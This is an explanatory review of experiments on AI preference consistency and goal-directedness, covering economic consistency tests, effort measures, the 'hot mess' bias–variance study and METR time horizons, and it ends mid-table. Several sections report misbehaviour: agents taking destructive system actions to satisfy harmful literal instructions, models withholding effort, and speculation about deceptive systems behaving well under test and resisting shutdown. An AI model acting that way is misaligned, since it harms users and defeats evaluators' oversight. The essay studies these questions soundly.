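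Some researchers have also used GARP, the test that economists give to shoppers and schoolchildren. Andrews describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, divided budgets between two options. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in each of four areas, including risk and food, which is higher than people score in similar experiments. Because such an early model scored almost perfectly, this version of the test can't reveal much improvement in later ones. Andrews points out that the experiment used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and that harder versions would be easy to run on AI.

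Andrews also cites Wen (2025), who found that models broke GARP considerably more often when told to act as a specialist, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert. This makes it unclear whether a test measures the preferences of the model or of the role it plays. If the role changes between questions, the model may contradict itself as two different people would, so Andrews suggests keeping the role fixed throughout a test.

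### Why the results differ

Mazeika and colleagues found that consistency rose with capability, and Wang and colleagues largely agreed, but Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern. One reason is that the tests differ in difficulty. A model produces a cycle only if it contradicts itself across three outcomes, which often had little in common in Mazeika and colleagues' test. To pass a ladder, it must make six small steps without a single dip. If each step independently had a 95% chance of going right, the model would pass 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% of the time, about what GPT-5.4 Mini scored with reasoning. A model with hardly any cycles could therefore still fail many ladders.

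Only Wang and colleagues' models had to do what they chose. In the other studies, models just stated a preference. This difference can't explain why the results disagree, because Mazeika and colleagues got much the same result as Wang and colleagues, while Ajayi and colleagues used almost the same questions as Mazeika and colleagues and got a different result.

Position bias matters more because the researchers treat it differently. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders and interpret the bias as indifference. Ajayi and colleagues also average over both orders. Wang and colleagues remove the bias when they measure strength but not when they count cycles. Buchanan and Foster measure it separately by offering two identical investments, and find that most models nearly always pick the same position. They consider this harmless because the model gets the same investment either way. A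 capable model with this habit would look inconsistent in Wang and colleagues' cycle counts but indifferent under Mazeika and colleagues' method.

The range of models probably matters too. Mazeika and colleagues' models range from half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 405 billion. The GPT-5.4 models differ in size but belong to one recent family. Consistency may rise quickly among weak models and then level off, as it did among the children in Oregon after age eleven.

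Wang and colleagues' results also don't separate the effect of capability from the effect of reasoning. The six least capable models in their sample answered without reasoning, while the six most capable either always reasoned or could choose to. Reasoning models had much less position bias on average, so some of the apparent effect of capability may come from reasoning about both options before answering. Reasoning can't explain the trend Mazeika and colleagues found, because they told every model to reply with a single letter.

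Of these experiments, the ones that switch a model's reasoning on and off come closest to testing the causal claim, because the model's training is the same in both conditions and only the amount of thinking before it answers differs. Consistency usually improves with reasoning on, which suggests that thinking itself can reduce contradictions. This fits with how fatigue seemed to make people's choices less stable. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) also found that models which reasoned more violated the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms less often.

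Comparisons between different models can't separate ability from training in this way. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 Mini may be more consistent than the large model because of distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. They also tested a version of GLM-4.5 from before it was trained to be an assistant. It scored 10.1%, compared with 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning. That gap exaggerates the effect of training, though, because the researchers calculated exact probabilities for the earlier version. Exact probabilities almost never tie, so that version couldn't easily pass by giving the same percentage at every step.

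Training can change a model's preferences directly. Buchanan and Foster trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B to be almost indifferent to risk and another to be more cautious, and each version's choices closely matched its target. Andrews proposes penalising models during training whenever their choices contradict one another, without specifying what their preferences should be. If developers did this, consistency in later models would be much weaker evidence that intelligence produces it.

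## Experiments on how fully AI models pursue an assigned goal

A model could consistently choose one option over another and still do very little to get it. Experiments in which researchers give a model a task and watch what it does mainly measure how hard it pursues a goal. Counting successes isn't enough, because a model may fail from either a lack of ability or a lack of effort.

### Adjusting for ability

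To adjust for ability, Everitt and colleagues calculate goal-directedness (GD) with this formula:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Pairs picked at random average 15 cm, the model's towers average 17 cm, and it would average 18 cm if it made full use of its ability:

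GD = (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 2/3 ≈ 0.67

The model achieved two thirds of the improvement over chance that it was capable of. A score of 1 means the model used its ability fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A less able model that could build towers averaging only 16 cm, and did so, would score 1 despite its shorter towers.

The researchers can easily find the actual and random scores, but they have to estimate the 18 cm. They first ask the model only to work out the height of one block, and they record its errors. A simulation then adds similar errors to the true heights of all the blocks, picks the two that seem tallest, and repeats this 10,000 times. The average result is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully while building a tower as when measuring is its only task.

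The estimate of a model's ability will be too low if the model is also careless in the simpler task. In one published run, Gemini 1.5 Flash measured a block three times and submitted the average, although the number of measurements was unlimited. If it was capable of measuring more carefully, its goal-directedness score will be too high.

### Building towers

Everitt and colleagues gave models four tasks with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. The measuring tool's readings were typically off by about a tenth of a block's height, and the models knew that repeated measurements would help.

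| Task | What the model had to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks | Finding the heights with the unreliable tool |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the shorter one as tall as possible | Comparing many arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and then build the towers | Random changes to a fifth of its actions, and irrelevant Wikipedia passages |
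| Combined | Plan and build the two towers without knowing the heights | All of the above |

The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks. They also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made them hard to test.

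Most of the models failed to use their full ability on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using theirs fully. The most common problem was that models measured too little. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when it needed the heights to build a tower than when finding a height was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without doing so.

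One possible explanation is that models perform worse as a conversation gets longer. To test this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they managed the whole task themselves, so length doesn't fully explain the problem.

Another explanation is that the models had competing goals. Developers may train models to give short answers and finish promptly, which discourages repeated measurements. Everitt and colleagues compare this to an animal that pursues food while trying to save energy. If they are right, a low score shows that a model puts limited effort into the assigned goal, but not that it is weakly goal-directed overall.

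The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the formula measures something fairly stable about each model. The researchers also tested persistence with a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed at a preset height, after which the model could rebuild it or give up. Models with higher scores on the main tasks generally rebuilt more, although the three Gemini models didn't fit this pattern.

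More able models were not clearly more goal-directed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, for example, were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan. Their extra skill lowered their goal-directedness scores because the formula sets a higher standard for more skilled models. This is weak evidence against a strong link between ability and effort, but a modest link would be hard to detect among eight models.

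### Encouragement and discouragement

Everitt and colleagues also varied the prompt, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. The model built better towers when encouraged and worse ones when discouraged, especially with five blocks. Even when encouraged, it fell far short of what it could have built.

A larger experiment had similar results. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, gave five models more than 1,300 tasks, with or without a motivating or demotivating sentence at the start. Another model then rated the quality of the answers and the effort they seemed to show. Demotivating sentences lowered both ratings in every model and made the answers shorter. Motivating sentences, such as the promise of a $1,000 reward, had mixed effects and tended to raise the effort ratings more than the quality ratings.

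Because Nahum and colleagues compared each model with itself, differences in ability can't explain the results. However, in one of their demotivating sentences, they told the model there was "no point in trying hard", which is almost an instruction to try less. A model that wrote a worse answer after reading it may have been following the user's apparent wishes as fully as before.

### Do newer models still hold back?

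The models tested on block-building date from early 2025 or before, and the five models in the motivation study are from the same generation. Newer models are far more capable, but they still don't always use their full ability.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, studied research and software tasks that gave models hours to improve their work. They compared pairs of runs in which the same model had reached similar scores on the same task by the same time, but only one run had stopped. The runs that continued gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on one set of tasks and 7.2 on the other. The models tested on the first set included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models that stopped could probably have improved their results too, though some runs may have continued because they had found a more promising approach.

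Making an agent continue is a more direct test. In *Infrathon*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 12 or 24 hours to make AI software more efficient. Whenever an agent tried to finish early, the system prompted it to keep working. In 135 of the 150 runs, the agent improved its best score in the second half of its time. Some of these agents would still have been working then without the prompts, but in three selected runs where the agents had declared the work complete, Zheng and colleagues report that further prompting raised their scores by 7–25%.

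### Pursuing an instruction too far

Models can also pursue an instruction when they should stop. For *Just Do It!?* (2025), Shayegani, Hines and colleagues designed 90 computer tasks in which a sensible assistant would refuse, ask a question or notice a problem. In one, the user asks the agent to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. In another, the user asks for 20,000 gigabytes of disk space, which the computer doesn't have. When the ordinary menus didn't work, agents tried more powerful commands, which sometimes left the machine unable to start.

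The researchers recorded both whether an agent tried to do something undesirable and whether it succeeded. On average, nine models tried in 80.8% of tasks and succeeded in 41.3%. Llama 3.2 11B, a small model, tried in 88.8% but succeeded in only 17.7%. Claude Opus 4 tried less often (63.3%) but succeeded more often (38.9%). The small model's lower success rate reflected less ability rather than more caution, so counting only successes would have been misleading. These percentages don't measure how common such behaviour is in ordinary use, because the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced it.

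Whether these agents are highly goal-directed depends on how an observer describes the goal. An agent that gives everyone access to the confidential files pursues the literal instruction very effectively but works against the user's purpose, which was to protect the files.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use an approach based on Dennett's intentional stance. They measure how well they can predict an agent's behavior by assuming it has a certain goal.

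Suppose a mouse can turn left or right, with cheese on one side, and turns towards the cheese 80% of the time. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants cheese, but sometimes makes mistakes, can choose the error rate that fits best and predict an 80% chance that it turns towards the cheese. The measure averages the natural logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to what actually happened, then subtracts the result for a random guess:

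Assuming the mouse wants cheese: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Guessing at random: ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

Goal-directedness: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always turns towards the cheese is perfectly predictable, so it scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because the measure shows that the cheese matters to the mouse but not whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

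Unlike Everitt and colleagues' formula, this measure doesn't adjust for ability. For example, two imaginary mice might both get the cheese 80% of the time, when a mouse acting at random would get it 50% of the time.

| Mouse | Prediction-based score | Ability-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Smells the cheese on the correct side 80% of the time and always follows its nose | 0.19 | (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1 |
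| Always smells it on the correct side but turns the other way 20% of the time | 0.19 | (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6 |

The mouse with the poor sense of smell does everything it can to get the cheese, while the other one doesn't. The prediction-based measure gives both mice the same score if the observer knows only where the cheese is. If the observer also knew what each mouse smelled, the mouse that always follows its nose would be perfectly predictable, and its score would rise to 0.69.

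MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the result therefore depends on which facts the observer includes. If the supposed goal can be about the agent's own actions, any agent that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score, including the robot that twitches on the floor forever. For this reason, they think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would reveal little.

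An agent whose goal is easy to reach also tends to look less goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent that had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the target area, even an agent that moved perfectly got a lower score for goal-directedness. A larger target is easier to reach without aiming at it, so reaching it is weaker evidence of a goal.

The measure can't always distinguish final goals from instrumental ones either. If an agent can affect its final goal only through an intermediate step, it will look at least as goal-directed towards that step as towards the goal. For example, if Mirela the lighthouse keeper could affect the lamp only through her supply of oil, an observer using this measure might conclude that she wanted oil for its own sake.

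Rajcic and Søgaard add that goals become much harder to measure when agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away, it may have a poor sense of smell or be trying to mislead its rival. The number of possibilities grows so quickly that an exact calculation soon becomes impractical.

### Looking inside a model

If an agent is mistaken about its surroundings, it may take a wrong turn while still trying to reach its goal. Arghal and colleagues tested for this by examining a model's internal activity as well as its moves. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, and gave it a text map of each grid it had to cross.

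The model's moves became less accurate as the task got harder. In grids 7 squares wide, 97% of moves were on a shortest route, compared with 79% in grids 15 squares wide. Accuracy also fell from 100% in open grids to 67% in mazes. The researchers then rotated or reflected the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes kept the difficulty the same and had no detectable effect on the results, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to familiar layouts.

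But the model also went for objects that had nothing to do with the goal. In one test, it picked up a useless key in 17% of runs. When two equally short paths led to the goal, it chose the one with a useless key in 67% of runs. It also reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in the same grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. All these experiments test assigned goals. The key comes closest to a goal that nobody assigned, but the model's moves can't show whether getting it was a goal.

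The researchers trained probes to read the model's internal activity and correctly identified about 70% of the squares in a grid. Their estimates of the model's position and the goal's were off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest grids. The probes could also read some of the model's plans. Before the model began its written reasoning, a probe predicted its next five moves correctly 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. After the reasoning, probes identified the grid less accurately but predicted the next move more accurately.

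Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's mistakes against the map they had recovered. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the recovered map. They take this as evidence that many of the model's errors came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This explanation is plausible, but the figure probably overstates the evidence for it. In a nearly open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the model closer to the goal, so a wrong move could easily match an inaccurate map by chance. The share of mistakes that matched the recovered map was indeed highest in grids with few walls (88%) and lowest in mazes (37%). Overall, the model's moves matched the real grid better than they matched the recovered map.

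It is also uncertain whether the model uses the information the probes recovered. When the researchers altered its activity at one layer to represent the goal or the model in a different place, its moves didn't change. They changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text.

### Comparing models of different sizes

None of these experiments cleanly tests whether greater ability makes a model pursue its goals harder. The eight block-building models came from three companies and differed in age and training as well as ability. The grid experiment used a single model, and MacDermott and colleagues used simple simulated agents.

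A better test would calculate the ability-adjusted score for several sizes of one model, all trained on the same material. The tasks would have to be difficult enough that even the largest model could improve its result by trying harder. If the score rose with size, differences in training material couldn't explain the increase. The researchers would still have to check that the larger models hadn't just become better at combining the subtasks, because the formula would count that improvement as greater goal-directedness.

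## A survey and experiments on inconsistent failure

A model can fail at a task by making the same mistake on every attempt or a different one each time. If intelligence makes agents more consistent, as the money-pump arguments suggest, very capable agents should mostly fail in the first way, for example by steadily pursuing the wrong goal. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed instead that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, an idea he called the hot mess theory. He pointed to people, who seem to be the most intelligent creatures on Earth and yet often undermine their own plans. If he is right, intelligence weakens goal-directedness by making agents less consistent, without giving them any reason to want less.

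### Ranking sixty minds by impression

Sohl-Dickstein tested his theory with a small survey, which Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Four people each listed examples from one category: AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people, or institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The rankers didn't know the theory and received the entries in random order.

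On average, entries that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence. Within each group, this pattern looked strong for living creatures (including people) and AI models, and moderate for organisations.

The rankers were a few of Sohl-Dickstein's acquaintances, all with PhDs or working on them. They largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because the coherence question combined three different ones. They had to judge how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior". A reader commenting on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critical post, pointed out that a thermostat does well on the first two because it has one simple goal. Google does worse because it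 has many, even if they don't conflict. The survey may therefore partly reflect a belief that intelligent things have more goals, rather than that their goals are less consistent.

Rankers may also mistake behaviour they don't understand for incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, but that we understand fewer of the things crows do. A crow that buries a nut and then digs it up again may look erratic to someone who didn't notice another crow watching.

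The choice of entries could also have created some of the pattern. Suppose a company becomes well known only if it is unusually clever or unusually single-minded. The well-known companies that aren't unusually clever will then all be single-minded, so the two qualities will seem opposed even if they are unrelated among companies in general. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot experiment and recommended replacing impressions with objective measures.

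### Splitting error in two

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, did this for AI models by giving them the same task many times. They divided each model's error into bias, which is how far its average result is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its results differ from one another:

Error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence = variance / error

For example, suppose three scales each weigh a 10 kg sack of flour twice.

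| Scale | Readings (kg) | Squared bias | Variance | Average squared error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 and 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| Second | 8 and 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Third | 11 and 13 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% |

The first scale is always wrong in the same way. The second is right on average but wrong each time it is used. The third has both faults.

Error-incoherence differs from incoherence in an agent's preferences. The academic who pays to swap contracts in a circle has incoherent preferences, but if she makes the same losing trades every time, her error-incoherence is zero.

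The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. The tasks included two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and the graduate-level science test GPQA. The models also had to fix real software problems in a test called SWE-bench and answer questions about safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. Each model attempted each question or problem at least 30 times.

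### Why a better model can have a higher score

Error-incoherence measures what share of the error comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Better model | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 80% |

The better model has a quarter of the other model's error, and its results vary less. Its error-incoherence is higher only because bias fell more than variance did, by 93% compared with 20%.

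For a single pass-or-fail test, improvement always has this effect. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and suppose that a model passes with probability p. Its average result is p and the right result is 1, so:

Bias² = (1 − p)²

Variance = p(1 − p)

Error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

Error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

The error-incoherence equals the pass rate. If a model's pass rate rises from 20% to 80%, its error-incoherence also rises from 20% to 80%, although its variance is 0.16 in both cases.

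Hägele and colleagues score software repairs in this way, but each repair has to pass several tests. They average the pass rates, giving more weight to the tests the model fails more often. This average can fall as a model improves, because tests that the model always passes no longer count, and the remaining tests may be mostly ones it always fails.

The researchers acknowledge that a model's error can fall while its error-incoherence rises. They chose a relative measure because they wanted to know what kind of mistakes remain as models improve. That is a reasonable question, but we can't tell from a relative measure whether a model has become less consistent overall.

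### Longer reasoning and more actions

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and the software problems by how many actions the model took. Their clearest result is that error-incoherence rose as the reasoning or the series of actions got longer, for every model and type of task they measured this way. Among the Qwen3 models, it rose at almost the same rate in small and large models, although the larger ones were more accurate.

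When asked a safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt. The researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable. When models replied in their own words instead of choosing from options, their replies generally varied more on questions that took more reasoning. These open-ended questions had no single right answer, so the researchers could measure only how much the replies varied.

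Models generally think longer about harder questions. One reader of the critical post therefore found the result trivial, since models make more mistakes on harder questions and mistakes add variance. But a model can also fail a hard question the same way every time, which adds bias. On a single pass-or-fail test, greater difficulty would lower error-incoherence, because the model would pass less often. So the rise was not inevitable, though difficulty may still explain part of it.

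To control for difficulty, the researchers split each model's attempts at the same question by whether they used more or less reasoning than usual. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. They found the same pattern on software problems when they compared attempts with more and fewer actions.

This comparison still doesn't show that longer thinking causes inconsistency. A model may think longer on attempts where it happens to be less certain, and then give more varied answers because of the uncertainty. Some questions may also have only one answer that a short argument can support but several that a long one can, so longer attempts would produce more varied answers whichever model made them.

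Hägele and colleagues ran a more direct test by increasing the models' reasoning budgets (how much thinking they are allowed). Accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This fits the finding that turning on reasoning usually makes models' preferences more consistent. It also suggests that long reasoning is often a sign of uncertainty rather than its cause.

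Averaging several answers reduced error-incoherence more reliably. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected from theory, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the better model in the example above, averaging four answers would cut variance from 0.08 to 0.02 and error-incoherence from 80% to 50%. Averaging sixteen would cut them to 0.005 and 20%.

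Averaging several attempts works for exam answers but seldom for actions. If an agent deletes a customer's files on one attempt, it can't average that with three others in which it would have kept them. Hägele and colleagues argue that variation therefore tends to build up over a long task unless something corrects it. If they are right, a capable agent could lose track of a goal over hundreds of steps even though it still has the goal.

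### Larger models

The effect of size was less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easiest questions and rose on the hardest, though the researchers describe the rise as noisy.

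The difference came mainly from variance, which fell much more slowly on hard questions, while bias fell at a similar rate in every group. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20 on both easy and hard questions, so its error-incoherence is 50%. A larger model has a squared bias of 0.05 on both, but a variance of 0.02 on easy questions and 0.10 on hard ones. Its error-incoherence is 29% on easy questions and 67% on hard ones, although it is more reliable than the small model on both.

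Ordinary improvement might produce both trends. On a hard question, a small model may choose the same wrong answer every time, while a larger one sometimes finds the right answer, so its answers vary more. On an easy question, the small model may be right most of the time and the larger one every time, so the larger model's answers vary less. Neither change would require the models' goals to become more or less consistent.

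The results also differed between model families. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that in Google's Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group. The post attributes the increases among Qwen3 models to noise. Meta's Llama 3 models didn't follow even the trend on hard MMLU questions. Hägele and colleagues themselves call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent" in their summary of the work. The experiments don't confirm the hot mess theory as a general rule, but they count against the assumption that a larger model's remaining mistakes will always be more systematic.

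### Learning to walk downhill

The last experiment was designed to separate aiming at the right goal from being able to reach it. An optimiser is a procedure that repeatedly makes changes to lower or raise some quantity. One kind works like a walker in fog trying to reach the bottom of a valley by always taking a step of the same length in the steepest downhill direction.

Hägele and colleagues calculated 20,000 such walks through a four-dimensional mathematical valley. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next step from the current position. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

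Bias measures how far the average finishing point was from the bottom of the valley, and variance measures how far apart the finishing points were. Larger networks finished closer to the bottom, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

The critical post argues that the smaller networks missed the bottom because they were unable to reach it, not because they had a different goal. This is a good objection, because some of them got stuck partway. Bias can therefore come from a lack of skill as well as from a different goal. The variance also differs in kind from the variance in the exam results. The networks always produced their most probable next output, so the same starting point would have led to the same path each time. Their finishing points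 varied because their starting points did.

The larger networks also followed the correct path for longer. If goal-directedness means reliably reaching an outcome from many starting points, the larger networks were more goal-directed, even though variance made up more of their remaining error.

### Does inconsistency make an agent less driven?

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that error-incoherence is weak evidence about whether an AI will pursue goals people don't want it to have. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of 99.9%, yet it would almost never fail. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question would have an error-incoherence of zero, but that consistency wouldn't show that it was pursuing a goal.

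Varied behaviour can also be the best way to achieve a goal. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock soon loses to anyone who notices, so a good player chooses unpredictably. One reader of the post pointed out that an observer who treated this variation as noise would mistake good play for incoherence. The outcome matters more than the moves here, since a chess player who wins with a different opening every day still wins consistently.

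The critics' other main argument is that an agent's influence matters more than how consistently it behaves. One reader thought Google was probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it is far more capable. Another argued that an intelligent agent might reasonably tolerate conflicts among its parts if fixing them would take effort better used on its goals. An inconsistent agent may also do more incidental damage. For example, a gardener who keeps changing her mind about where to put a pond will probably dig up more ants' nests than one who gets it right the first time.

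Sohl-Dickstein allowed for this in 2023, when he suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it uses coherently. An agent with 10 units of capability that uses 80% of them coherently has 8 units of effective capability, while one with 100 units that uses 30% coherently has 30. The second agent is less coherent but pursues its goals with almost four times as much effective capability. More intelligent agents could therefore be less consistent, as the hot mess theory claims, and still pursue their goals more strongly.

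Inconsistent mistakes may still be weak evidence about goals. In the comments on the critical post, one reader argued that a highly capable system with a settled but wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, because it would be able to achieve that goal. The reader's example was an AI that learned to run to the right in a video game instead of going for a coin. If capable models fail in many different ways, that is some reason to think they don't have a settled wrong goal. But it is evidence only about the situations researchers tested, and a model with such a goal might behave well until it had a chance to achieve it.

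### Replies and remaining limits

Hägele and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. They describe a language model as a dynamical system, meaning one whose present state at least partly determines how it changes next. Only a vanishingly small share of all possible dynamical systems optimise one fixed quantity. The critical post answers that the same is true of systems that can write grammatical English, yet language models do this very well because developers don't pick systems at random. One of the researchers accepted this comparison and replied that the argument was meant to show that developers have to work for every useful property, including consistent pursuit of a goal. Developers are working hard on that consistency, which makes the argument much weaker as a prediction.

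The researchers also changed some of their wording. In a reply below the critical post, one of them wrote that "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher also acknowledged that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied, especially about superintelligence. The abstract of the conference version of *The Hot Mess of AI* says that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, but the revised version limits this claim to their failures.

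They still think that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In reply to the objection that they had ignored AI systems that deceive their developers, one of them argued that such a system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome people didn't want. That is true only if researchers measure that outcome. If the system behaved well during tests and waited for a better opportunity, its few test errors could be entirely random.

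Measuring bias and variance also requires a target, such as a correct answer or a set of software tests. Hägele and colleagues say this limits what they can measure about open-ended goals and hidden objectives. Their experiments therefore can't show how many things a model wants or how long it keeps wanting them. They also didn't test whether the mistakes within a single long attempt all point in the same direction, as they would if an agent had adopted a different goal partway through.

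The researchers' conclusion also depends on developers training models towards the right target. They believe that their own tasks met this condition, but they worry about cases that don't. Suppose an online shop wants satisfied customers but rewards its AI assistant for ending conversations quickly. The assistant's bias then has two parts: how far its behaviour is from what the shop rewards, and how far what the shop rewards is from what it wants. With invented numbers:

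| | Bias from imperfect learning | Bias from the wrong target | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early assistant | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| More capable assistant | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 20% |

The more capable assistant's total error is a tenth as large, but most of it comes from doing exactly what the shop trained it to do. Hägele and colleagues expect that if developers choose their targets badly, this kind of bias will dominate as models improve. Greater ability would then make an AI's failures more consistent, contrary to the hot mess theory.

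## Records of AI agents on long tasks and in open-ended conversation

In November 2023 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argued that an AI can hardly become good at long tasks without coming to want things. He meant "want" in the behaviourist sense, judged by what a system reliably brings about. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that a system could do long tasks while wanting only what people told it to want. AI agents have since taken on much longer tasks, and their records bear on both views, mainly by showing how persistently and strongly the agents pursue goals.

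### What the two views predict

Soares reasoned that long plans go wrong in ways nobody can foresee. An agent that pursued something new after every setback would never finish, so one that does finish must keep returning to its target. We don't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it threw out the oranges someone had put in it, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

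He added, with less argument, that the target needn't be the one the developers trained for. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but people came to want good meals and admiring friends, and they eventually invented birth control. An AI whose wants differed from its training target in a similar way would treat anyone who tried to shut it down as another obstacle.

Christiano agreed that more capable systems would probably want more things, but he thought Soares had overstated the connection with long tasks. People could ask a system at each step which action would best achieve X, and it would adapt its advice as obstacles appeared. Such a system wants X by Soares's definition, but it would work towards Y if people asked about Y instead. Christiano expected a different kind of want to grow with ability. A system trained to earn high rewards in many situations might come to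 want the reward, or something that usually came with it.

Another participant compared this to a manager who keeps a six-month plan and gives an employee an hour's work at a time, so the employee needn't care how the plan turns out. One defender of Soares answered that a want is still a want if people can see and control it. That is true, but only Soares's second claim is then in dispute.

| Situation | What Soares's view suggests | What Christiano's view suggests |
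|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the assigned task | The agent finds a way round it | The agent finds a way round it |
| People replace the task with another | The agent may keep steering towards something else | The agent switches to the new task |
| Nobody assigns a task | The agent pursues a target of its own | The agent does little that lasts, apart from whatever training rewarded |

Success on longer tasks therefore can't show which of them is right. One participant tried to arrange a bet on whether AI could write good novels while remaining as much of a tool as GPT-4, but admitted he didn't know how to measure the second part.

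### How long a task can agents finish?

The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is:

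P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's typical long task is repairing a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new problem, which is very close to what Soares had in mind.

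When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Later figures come from METR, The Decoder and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Figures for the most recent model come from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

| Model | Published | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
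|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours | |
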